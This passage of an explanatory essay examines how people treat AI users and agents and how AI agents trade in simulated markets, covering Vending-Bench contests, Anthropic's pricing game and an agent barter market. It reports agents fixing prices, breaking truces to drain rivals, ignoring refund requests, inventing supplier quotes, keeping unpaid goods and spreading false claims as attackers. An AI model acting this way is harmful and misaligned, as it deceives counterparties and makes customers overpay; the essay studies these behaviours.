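The same people also played a game in which a group's payoff depended on its least hard-working member. With AI advice, effort fell from 12.6 to 10.4 hours out of 20, although the researchers had predicted that the advice would help people see the benefit of everyone working hard.

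People who thought others might use AI felt less close to them. They also thought others would consider a lower contribution appropriate (6.6 tokens, down from 8.6), but their predictions of what others would actually contribute barely changed. The possibility of AI use may therefore have mainly reduced what people felt they owed the group, rather than made them fear being exploited.

Unequal rules might explain part of the result. The participants who contributed less had learned that others might use AI, which they themselves were forbidden to use. Someone barred from using a calculator might also resent group members who had one. A useful control would give some members an advantage other than AI, such as extra time or advice from a human expert.

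How often chatbots give selfish advice depends on the model. When researchers asked ChatGPT 5.3 Instant for advice on the public goods game 100 times, it recommended contributing nothing in 95 replies. Gemini 3 Fast recommended contributing nothing in 43 replies and everything in 54.

Some people will go beyond withholding a contribution and pay to destroy someone else's earnings. In the money-burning experiment by Niszczota and Grützner, workers earned a £1 bonus for correctly counting emojis in five pictures, and some could press a button to see a language model's answer. A representative sample of 491 people in the UK then decided whether to destroy these workers' bonuses. Each participant in the sample had 40p to spend, and every penny spent destroyed 5p.

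On average, the deciders destroyed 36% of the bonus of workers who had used the model for all five tasks. People in money-burning games also destroy the earnings of those who have done nothing unusual, so this figure doesn't isolate the effect of using AI. Better evidence of an effect is that destruction rose steadily with the number of tasks for which a worker had used the model. Every worker had earned the same bonus, so envy of the money alone can't explain the increase. The deciders probably thought that workers who had used the model deserved less.

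Honesty about AI use didn't reliably protect workers. Those who said they hadn't used the model lost more than those whose non-use was on record, presumably because deciders didn't believe them. At high levels of use, workers who admitted it lost less than those whose use was visible. Using a verifiable record instead of self-reports would therefore help honest non-users but hurt heavy users.

The design probably made AI use stand out. Each decider judged 13 cases that differed mainly in how much a worker had used the model, which encourages people to treat the workers differently. The task also made the model look like a way to avoid work. People might react less harshly to someone who used AI to translate a contract.

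A surrogate goal couldn't protect these workers. Alice wants the market, so she will settle for any threat that gets it. But a person who destroys a bonus because they think the worker didn't deserve it isn't demanding anything, and burning their own money wouldn't satisfy them.

### Why the results differ

The experiments disagree partly because "AI" refers to different things in them. Wang and colleagues measured how people treat a machine whose behavior they can observe. Godazgar and colleagues measured the effect of attaching an "AI" label to human behavior. In the Bonn and money-burning experiments, the other party was always a person. An agent that behaves fairly could be treated well by people who can observe its behavior and still get worse opening offers from people who know only that it is an AI.

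The response options also matter. A prisoner's dilemma records only whether someone cooperates, so it can miss a mild bias that shows up when people divide 12 points. This may be one reason Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues found no gap in one-shot games. Another is that people may cooperate with a human partner to build a relationship when they will meet again, but see no point in doing so with a program. That would create a gap only in repeated games.

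Conversation may help people and agents cooperate. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, had 126 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas with GPT-5.2, and cooperation was high when people could chat with it. Results from experiments without conversation may therefore not apply to agents that can explain themselves. But conversation isn't sufficient, because people still took advantage of the cooperative agents of Wang and colleagues, which could also talk.

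Culture also makes a difference. Deroy and colleagues later found that people in the United States cooperated less with artificial agents than with humans, while people in Japan treated both alike and felt similarly about exploiting either. A penalty measured in one country may therefore not apply in another.

None of these experiments tests a single negotiation over real money between an agent and a person who has had no earlier rounds in which to learn how such agents behave. Negotiating agents will often face this situation. Researchers could test it by having each participant negotiate once and separately varying whether the other side is a machine, whether the participant knows what it is, and whether it bargains generously or fairly.

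## Agents that trade in markets

An agent that runs a business competes with the same rivals every day, but it may buy from a supplier it has never contacted and sell to a customer who never comes back. *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulation by the San Francisco start-up Andon Labs, includes all three kinds of counterparty. A model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year, finding suppliers by email, setting prices and answering customers' refund requests. In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can also trade with each other.

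In July 2026, Andon Labs ran a contest between Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The Japanese site TechFeed reports that the agents knew their rivals were AI agents but saw them only under human pseudonyms, so they couldn't tell which model they faced.

### Broken price agreements

According to the news site Dagens, Sol persuaded the other two early on to charge at least $2.15 per drink, then charged $2.14 itself. Opus 5 matched the cut and later proposed truces. Judging by its reasoning logs, it planned to break them at once to drain its rivals' cash. It also offered rivals cheap stock if they charged the retail prices it wanted.

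TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, Sol broke 2 and Kimi broke 1, and attributes the figures to Andon Labs' post on the contest. A later post from the company, *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), supports the general picture, reporting that Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its arena games.

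The counts are hard to interpret without knowing how many truces each model agreed to. Opus 5 may have broken nearly every truce it made, or it may have made far more truces than its rivals. The counts also depend on who broke the truce first, since a seller that cuts its price after a rival has cheated is retaliating.

TechRepublic and Dagens both mistakenly give Opus 5's average balance in the contest as $11,182, and Dagens concludes that Opus 5 effectively won. On Andon Labs' leaderboard, that figure is Opus 5's average when it ran a machine alone. TechFeed puts the contest balances at about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi, so Opus 5, which broke the most truces, came second.

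### Why a year of dealing didn't produce trust

In theory, a price agreement between rivals who meet every day is fairly easy to keep. Suppose n sellers with equal costs share a daily profit of π at the agreed price. A seller who undercuts slightly takes all the customers for one day, after which a price war wipes out everyone's profit. If another day follows with probability δ, keeping the agreement is worth π/[n(1 − δ)] and breaking it is worth almost π, so keeping it is better when

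δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

With three sellers the threshold is 2/3. A seller with months of the year left is far above it.

The fixed end of the year probably explains little. The models Pal and colleagues tested cooperated in earlier rounds even though they knew which round was last, and Sol undercut its rivals early in the contest.

The models' goal is a better explanation for their behavior. Under the single-player prompt, a model is "judged solely on your bank account balance", so it can benefit from a truce that raises its balance. But TechRepublic describes the goal of the contest as making more money than the other models. An agent whose only goal is to finish first gains nothing from a truce that makes everyone equally richer, and it may accept a loss if a rival loses more. Andon Labs says that agents in the arena are scored individually, so this explanation depends on whether the models treated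 the contest as a race.

Agents also faced little punishment for cheating. They could report misconduct to the simulated management, but every report got the same automatic reply and no action followed. The only penalty was a price war, which could remove the rival who would retaliate, because a machine that can't pay its $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row goes out of business. The agents on Anthropic's server could similarly prevent retaliation when they were able to lock each other out.

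A seller can also undercut its rivals without giving up much. If a drink costs $1.35 wholesale, lowering the price from $2.15 to $2.14 reduces the margin from 80 cents to 79. If three sellers share the customers equally, the cut raises the seller's profit as long as its share grows from 33.3% to at least 33.8%.

These incentives don't force models to collude and cheat. In September, Andon Labs ran four arena games between Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7, and none of the models colluded. Opus 5.5 considered collusion and rejected it about thirty times, by Andon Labs' count. It faced different rivals from Opus 5, but its repeated refusals suggest that the model itself had changed.

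### Cooperation at the buyers' expense

Sellers in a pricing game run by Anthropic cooperated much more smoothly. They played in groups of three to eight agents, each with the same wholesale cost and the goal of maximising its own profit. In a Bertrand game like this one, sellers set prices and buyers go to the cheapest, so competing sellers undercut each other until the price is close to cost. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. One agent remarked in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by round three the agents had agreed on explicit minimum prices.

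Anthropic then removed every direct communication channel, and the agents used a public listings board to match each other's prices to the penny. Sellers can coordinate through posted prices without sending messages. Suppose the wholesale cost is 10, all sellers charge 15, and each expects the others to match any cut at once. A seller that drops to 14 gains no customers and earns 4 per sale instead of 5, so no seller cuts its price.

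Identical prices don't prove collusion, because competition also pushes sellers to the same price, close to cost. Anthropic describes the price matching as collusion but gives no prices for this version, so it isn't clear how much buyers would have overpaid.

The same kind of goal produced stable agreements in one simulation and broken ones in the other, so the goal can't fully explain why agreements broke. The vending-machine agents had different suppliers and many products, which makes an agreement harder to specify and monitor. They also ran on three different models. If Anthropic's sellers were copies of one model, as its server agents were, they would have been better able to predict one another.

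To see how a cartel affects buyers, suppose they buy 100 − 5p drinks a day at price p and each drink costs the sellers 10. A buyer's gain is the most they would have paid minus the price.

| | Sellers compete, price 10 | Sellers collude, price 15 |
|---|---|---|
| **Drinks sold** | 50 | 25 |
| **Sellers' profit** | 0 | 125 |
| **Buyers' gain** | 250 | 62.5 |
| **Total** | 250 | 187.5 |

The buyers lose 187.5. The sellers get 125 of that, and nobody gets the other 62.5, because some people who would have bought a drink at 10 don't buy one at the higher price. Yet the higher price would count as a complete success in a cooperation rate calculated over the sellers alone, because the buyers aren't players in the game.

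Sol's one-cent price cut deceived its rivals but saved its customers money, whereas a cartel that holds makes customers pay more. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes an earlier arena game in which Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel and the price of bottled water rose to $3. "My pricing coordination worked!" the model wrote. It also directed competitors to expensive suppliers and sold chocolate bars at a considerable markup to rivals that badly needed stock.

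A mediator or binding contract between the sellers, like those that raised scores in CoopEval, could have kept the $2.15 price floor in place, but courts refuse to enforce price-fixing agreements for good reason. Opus 5 noted at one point that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels. According to TechRepublic, it later proposed splitting up products between sellers and setting minimum prices anyway.

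### A barter market with room to cheat

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) simulates a market in which 18 agents, all running on DeepSeek-V3, barter three goods over 200 rounds. Each agent can produce only one of the goods. It loses 1 point for every unit it produces and gains 3 points for every unit it consumes of the other two. The prompt tells the agents that they have no obligation to cooperate and that their only goal is to maximise their own total.

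In each round, agents decide how much to produce. They then negotiate through private messages to their seven to nine neighbours and public messages to everyone. They propose trades, such as one unit of A for one unit of B. An agent that receives an offer can accept it, reject it, or take the goods without delivering its own. At the end of the round, agents consume what they need.

In an honest one-for-one swap, each side spends 1 point on production and gains 3 from consumption, for a profit of 2. If one side cheats, the victim loses its 1 point, while the cheat gains 3 and keeps its own unit. Stored goods shrink by 20% between rounds and the program rounds down, so a single leftover unit disappears unless the cheat trades it before the round ends.

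Ng and Shen compared communication alone with seven added mechanisms. In every version, agents saw how often each partner had defected and the details of their last five rounds of trade with that partner. Ng and Shen added four hostile agents after round 50, four more after round 100, and another eight after round 150. These agents followed a fixed program and cheated every time. The table shows the points earned by the average honest agent.

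| Version | What it adds | Rounds 1–50, no hostile agents | Rounds 151–200, 16 hostile agents | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | The program carries out a trade if both sides delegate it | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Network rewiring | Agents can drop neighbours and request new ones | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Governance | Automatic warnings, fines and suspensions | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Communication only | Nothing | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
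| Contracts | A 6-point penalty for failing to deliver | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Reputation | A public score based on past trades | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Court | Victims can pay 1 point to file a complaint | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Sanctions | Anyone can spend 1 point to remove 3 from another agent | 189 | 160 | 685 |

Honest agents earned 29% more with mediation than with communication alone. Agents delegated 57.8% of their trades, and none cheated in the rest. Mediation was the only version in which earnings rose every time more hostile agents arrived, which Ng and Shen take as a sign of resilience. But the agents may have become better traders over time. A mediated market run for 200 rounds without hostile agents would have been a useful control.

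The market also survived without any mechanism. With communication alone, honest agents earned about 6.4 points a round before the hostile agents arrived and still earned 5.7 when hostile agents made up nearly half the population. This baseline result does not support Ng and Shen's premise that trade between unconstrained, self-interested agents tends to collapse. Agents could meet the same neighbours again and remembered who had cheated them, so direct reciprocity may have been enough to sustain trade.

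### Mechanisms that did worse than nothing

Four of the seven mechanisms left honest agents with less than communication alone did. Each version had only one run, so the small losses with contracts and reputation could be due to chance. The losses with sanctions and the court were much larger.

With sanctions available, agents earned 129 points less in the first 50 rounds than with communication alone, before any hostile agents had arrived. Ng and Shen blame the failure of sanctions on free-riding, because a selfish agent would rather let others spend points on punishment. But if nobody had punished anyone, agents should have earned about the same in both cases. Each point an agent spends on sanctions lowers the group's total earnings by 4 points, so if sanctions caused the whole gap, the average agent spent about 0.65 points a round on them.

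Ordinary agents may have been destroying each other's earnings. The targets couldn't see who had punished them, and Abbink and Sadrieh found that people destroy more of a partner's money when they can hide their part in the loss. The threat of sanctions may instead have discouraged trade. Counting the sanctions agents imposed in the first 50 rounds would help separate the two explanations.

The court's results are also puzzling. A victim pays 1 point to file a complaint and receives 3 if it wins, a net gain of 2. If the court rejects the complaint, the victim loses the fee and pays a fine of 2. Filing is therefore worthwhile when the chance of winning is above 60%, and a real victim should win much more often than that because the court checks complaints against a public record of trades. Ng and Shen think the fee and the risk of a fine deter agents from filing. But that would not explain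 why these agents earned 35% less than the baseline in the first 50 rounds, since an unused court should not reduce earnings.

The reputation score is poor at identifying cheats. Every agent starts with a perfect score of 1, so the hostile agents looked completely trustworthy when they arrived. After each trade, the new score is 0.9 times the old one, plus 0.1 if the trade succeeded. A newcomer that always cheats still has a score of 0.53 after six trades, and an agent that cheats in one trade out of ten stays at around 0.9.

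Contracts had the highest average in CoopEval but did poorly here. Agents had to propose, review and sign a separate contract for each deal, and they made only 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 under communication alone. One side breached 708 of the 3,330 contracts that came due. Many of these breaches don't look like attempts to gain points, because failing to deliver one unit saves at most 1 point of production cost and incurs a 6-point penalty. Hostile agents may have caused them, or agents may have promised more than they could produce.

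Governance divided the gains most equally, but its main alarm goes off only when an agent cheats in more than 40% of its trades over five rounds, so an agent could cheat every third partner without triggering it. A second alarm detects repeated cheating of the same partner.

### Attackers that talk

Ng and Shen then attacked the mediated market with hostile agents that also ran on DeepSeek-V3. They wrote six versions of the attackers' prompt, using each version's failures to improve the next. With the first version, honest agents earned 14% more than they had with the hard-coded cheats, apparently because the attackers gave them extra partners to trade with. The sixth version reduced honest agents' earnings from 1,556 points to 1,350, which Ng and Shen calculate as a 13.3% loss.

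The sixth version used two tactics. An attacker would mention a real trade from the public record and add a false claim about a motive, for example that the partner was saving its best prices for somebody else. The listener could confirm the trade but couldn't disprove the motive. Attackers also sent hundreds of attractive offers that they didn't intend to honour. In rounds 51 to 100, trades between honest agents fell by 28.5%, from 1,912 to 1,367, although there were only four attackers.

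Ng and Shen conclude that attackers can weaken mediation but not defeat it. The best evidence for mediation in their study is that honest agents kept earning points in every round, and earned more under the sixth attack than agents with only communication had earned against much cruder cheats.

The 13.3% figure compares clever attackers with crude ones rather than with none, so it doesn't measure the full damage. Ng and Shen define a robust mechanism partly by comparison with an unprotected market under the same attack, but they didn't run the sixth version on an unprotected market. Chance could also account for some of the loss, because they ran each prompt only once and the first version shifted earnings by about as much in the opposite direction.

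After each group of hostile agents arrived, honest agents took 10 to 20 rounds to learn to avoid them or use the mediator with them, so a buyer who deals with a stranger only once has no time to learn this.

### Suppliers and customers met once

The vending-machine agents' dealings with new suppliers and unhappy customers are closer to one-off trade. A customer who wants a refund has already paid and can't retaliate, much like the investor in a one-shot trust game. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 paid $8.54 in refunds across six arena games, while Sol paid $655. In one game, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and tokens and had no clear penalty.

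Treating customers better cost Sol little, and it still won. If Sol's total covers the same six games, it paid about $109 per game, or roughly 1.5% of its final balance.

The September models didn't collude with rivals, but they did mistreat suppliers. On the sixth day of one game, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, a price it had asked its own supplier for and not received. The competing supplier matched the $1.00. In another game, Opus 5.5 lowered the prices it had paid its previous distributor by about 21% and told a new supplier that the distributor had charged these lower prices "for months", although it had bought from that distributor for about three weeks.

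Grok 4.7 invented price quotes too, and its notes included a policy of hiding duplicate shipments from suppliers. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for and was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers. Andon Labs counts a false price as a lie only if the model could see the true price or its reasoning showed that it had made the false one up.

A model can do well without lying. GPT-6 Astra has the highest single-player average, $15,515, and Andon Labs reports that it never lied. GPT-6 Sol, which did lie, averaged $14,428, and Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235.

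When a buyer invents a rival quote, the lie mostly moves money from the supplier to the buyer, since the sodas are probably sold either way. The damage grows if suppliers learn to disbelieve quotes, because an honest buyer can no longer use a better offer to bargain. Agents can also be the victims. Futurism quotes Andon Labs on a game in which GPT-5.1 paid a supplier before getting an order specification, then learned that the supplier had gone out of business.

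These examples show that current models will lie to a stranger for profit, but not how often they would do so in ordinary trade. The suppliers and customers are simulated, and the single-player prompt makes the bank balance the only goal. Andon Labs could rerun the games with a sentence added to the prompt that forbids lying to suppliers and fixing prices with rivals. If the lies stopped, the goal would be the main problem, and owners could easily fix it.

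A proper test of one-off trade would use agents as both buyers and sellers, and each pair would trade only once. Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market where agents buy and sell, could be suitable for this. Researchers could give some sellers products with defects that the sellers can hide, then measure how often they hide them, what buyers pay, and how many worthwhile deals fail because buyers don't trust the seller.

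### What safeguards add to a single deal

Anthropic points out that agents enter a market with "no reputation to lose, no court to appeal to". People who trade with strangers rely on identity checks, reviews, escrow and contracts to provide the safeguards that a single meeting lacks.

An identity check ties a stranger to a name it can't easily discard, so reviews and legal claims can be linked to that name. Agents kept their names throughout both Ng and Shen's market and the gossip experiments of Zhu and colleagues, so neither study tests what a check would add. The check should probably identify the agent's owner rather than its model, since Del Giudice and colleagues found that teams split into blocs when model families were visible.

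Reviews let later customers punish a seller that the reviewer will never meet again. In Zhu and colleagues' simulated market, reviews led DeepSeek sellers to choose high quality almost every time, but in Ng and Shen's market, a public score did no better than communication alone. One easy change to test would be starting newcomers at a middling score and lowering it faster when they cheat.

Escrow lets two agents trade without either having to go first. Suppose a buyer pays $100 for a product that costs the seller $60 to supply. If the buyer pays in advance and the two will never meet again, the seller makes $40 by delivering and $100 by keeping the money without delivering. With escrow, a third party holds the $100 until the product arrives, so the seller makes $40 by delivering and nothing by not delivering.

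The temptation then passes to the buyer, who could accept the product and deny having received it. If the escrow service wrongly believes such a denial with probability e, and otherwise charges a fine f, lying gains the buyer

100e − f(1 − e)

on average. With a service that errs one time in ten, a fine of a little over $11 is enough to make honesty the better choice.

Ng and Shen's mediator works like an escrow service that never makes mistakes, and the results are the most direct evidence that agents will use such a service. The goods in their market are identical units, though, and the program can detect whether an agent has delivered them. Escrow would have protected GPT-5.1's advance payment, but it gives less protection to a buyer of research or software, who may discover faults long after the service has released the money.

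A binding contract can cover faults that appear later, because it keeps the seller liable after payment. The conflicting results in CoopEval and in Ng and Shen's market suggest that simple contracts help agents when a program applies them automatically, but that contracts help much less when agents must negotiate a new one for each small purchase. A platform could offer one standard contract for each type of sale, though neither experiment tested that.

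All four safeguards protect the parties to a deal, so they would also protect a cartel. A platform that enforces contracts between buyers and sellers should refuse to enforce agreements between sellers on prices. It would also have to monitor prices, because Anthropic's sellers needed only a public listings board to match each other's prices to the penny.
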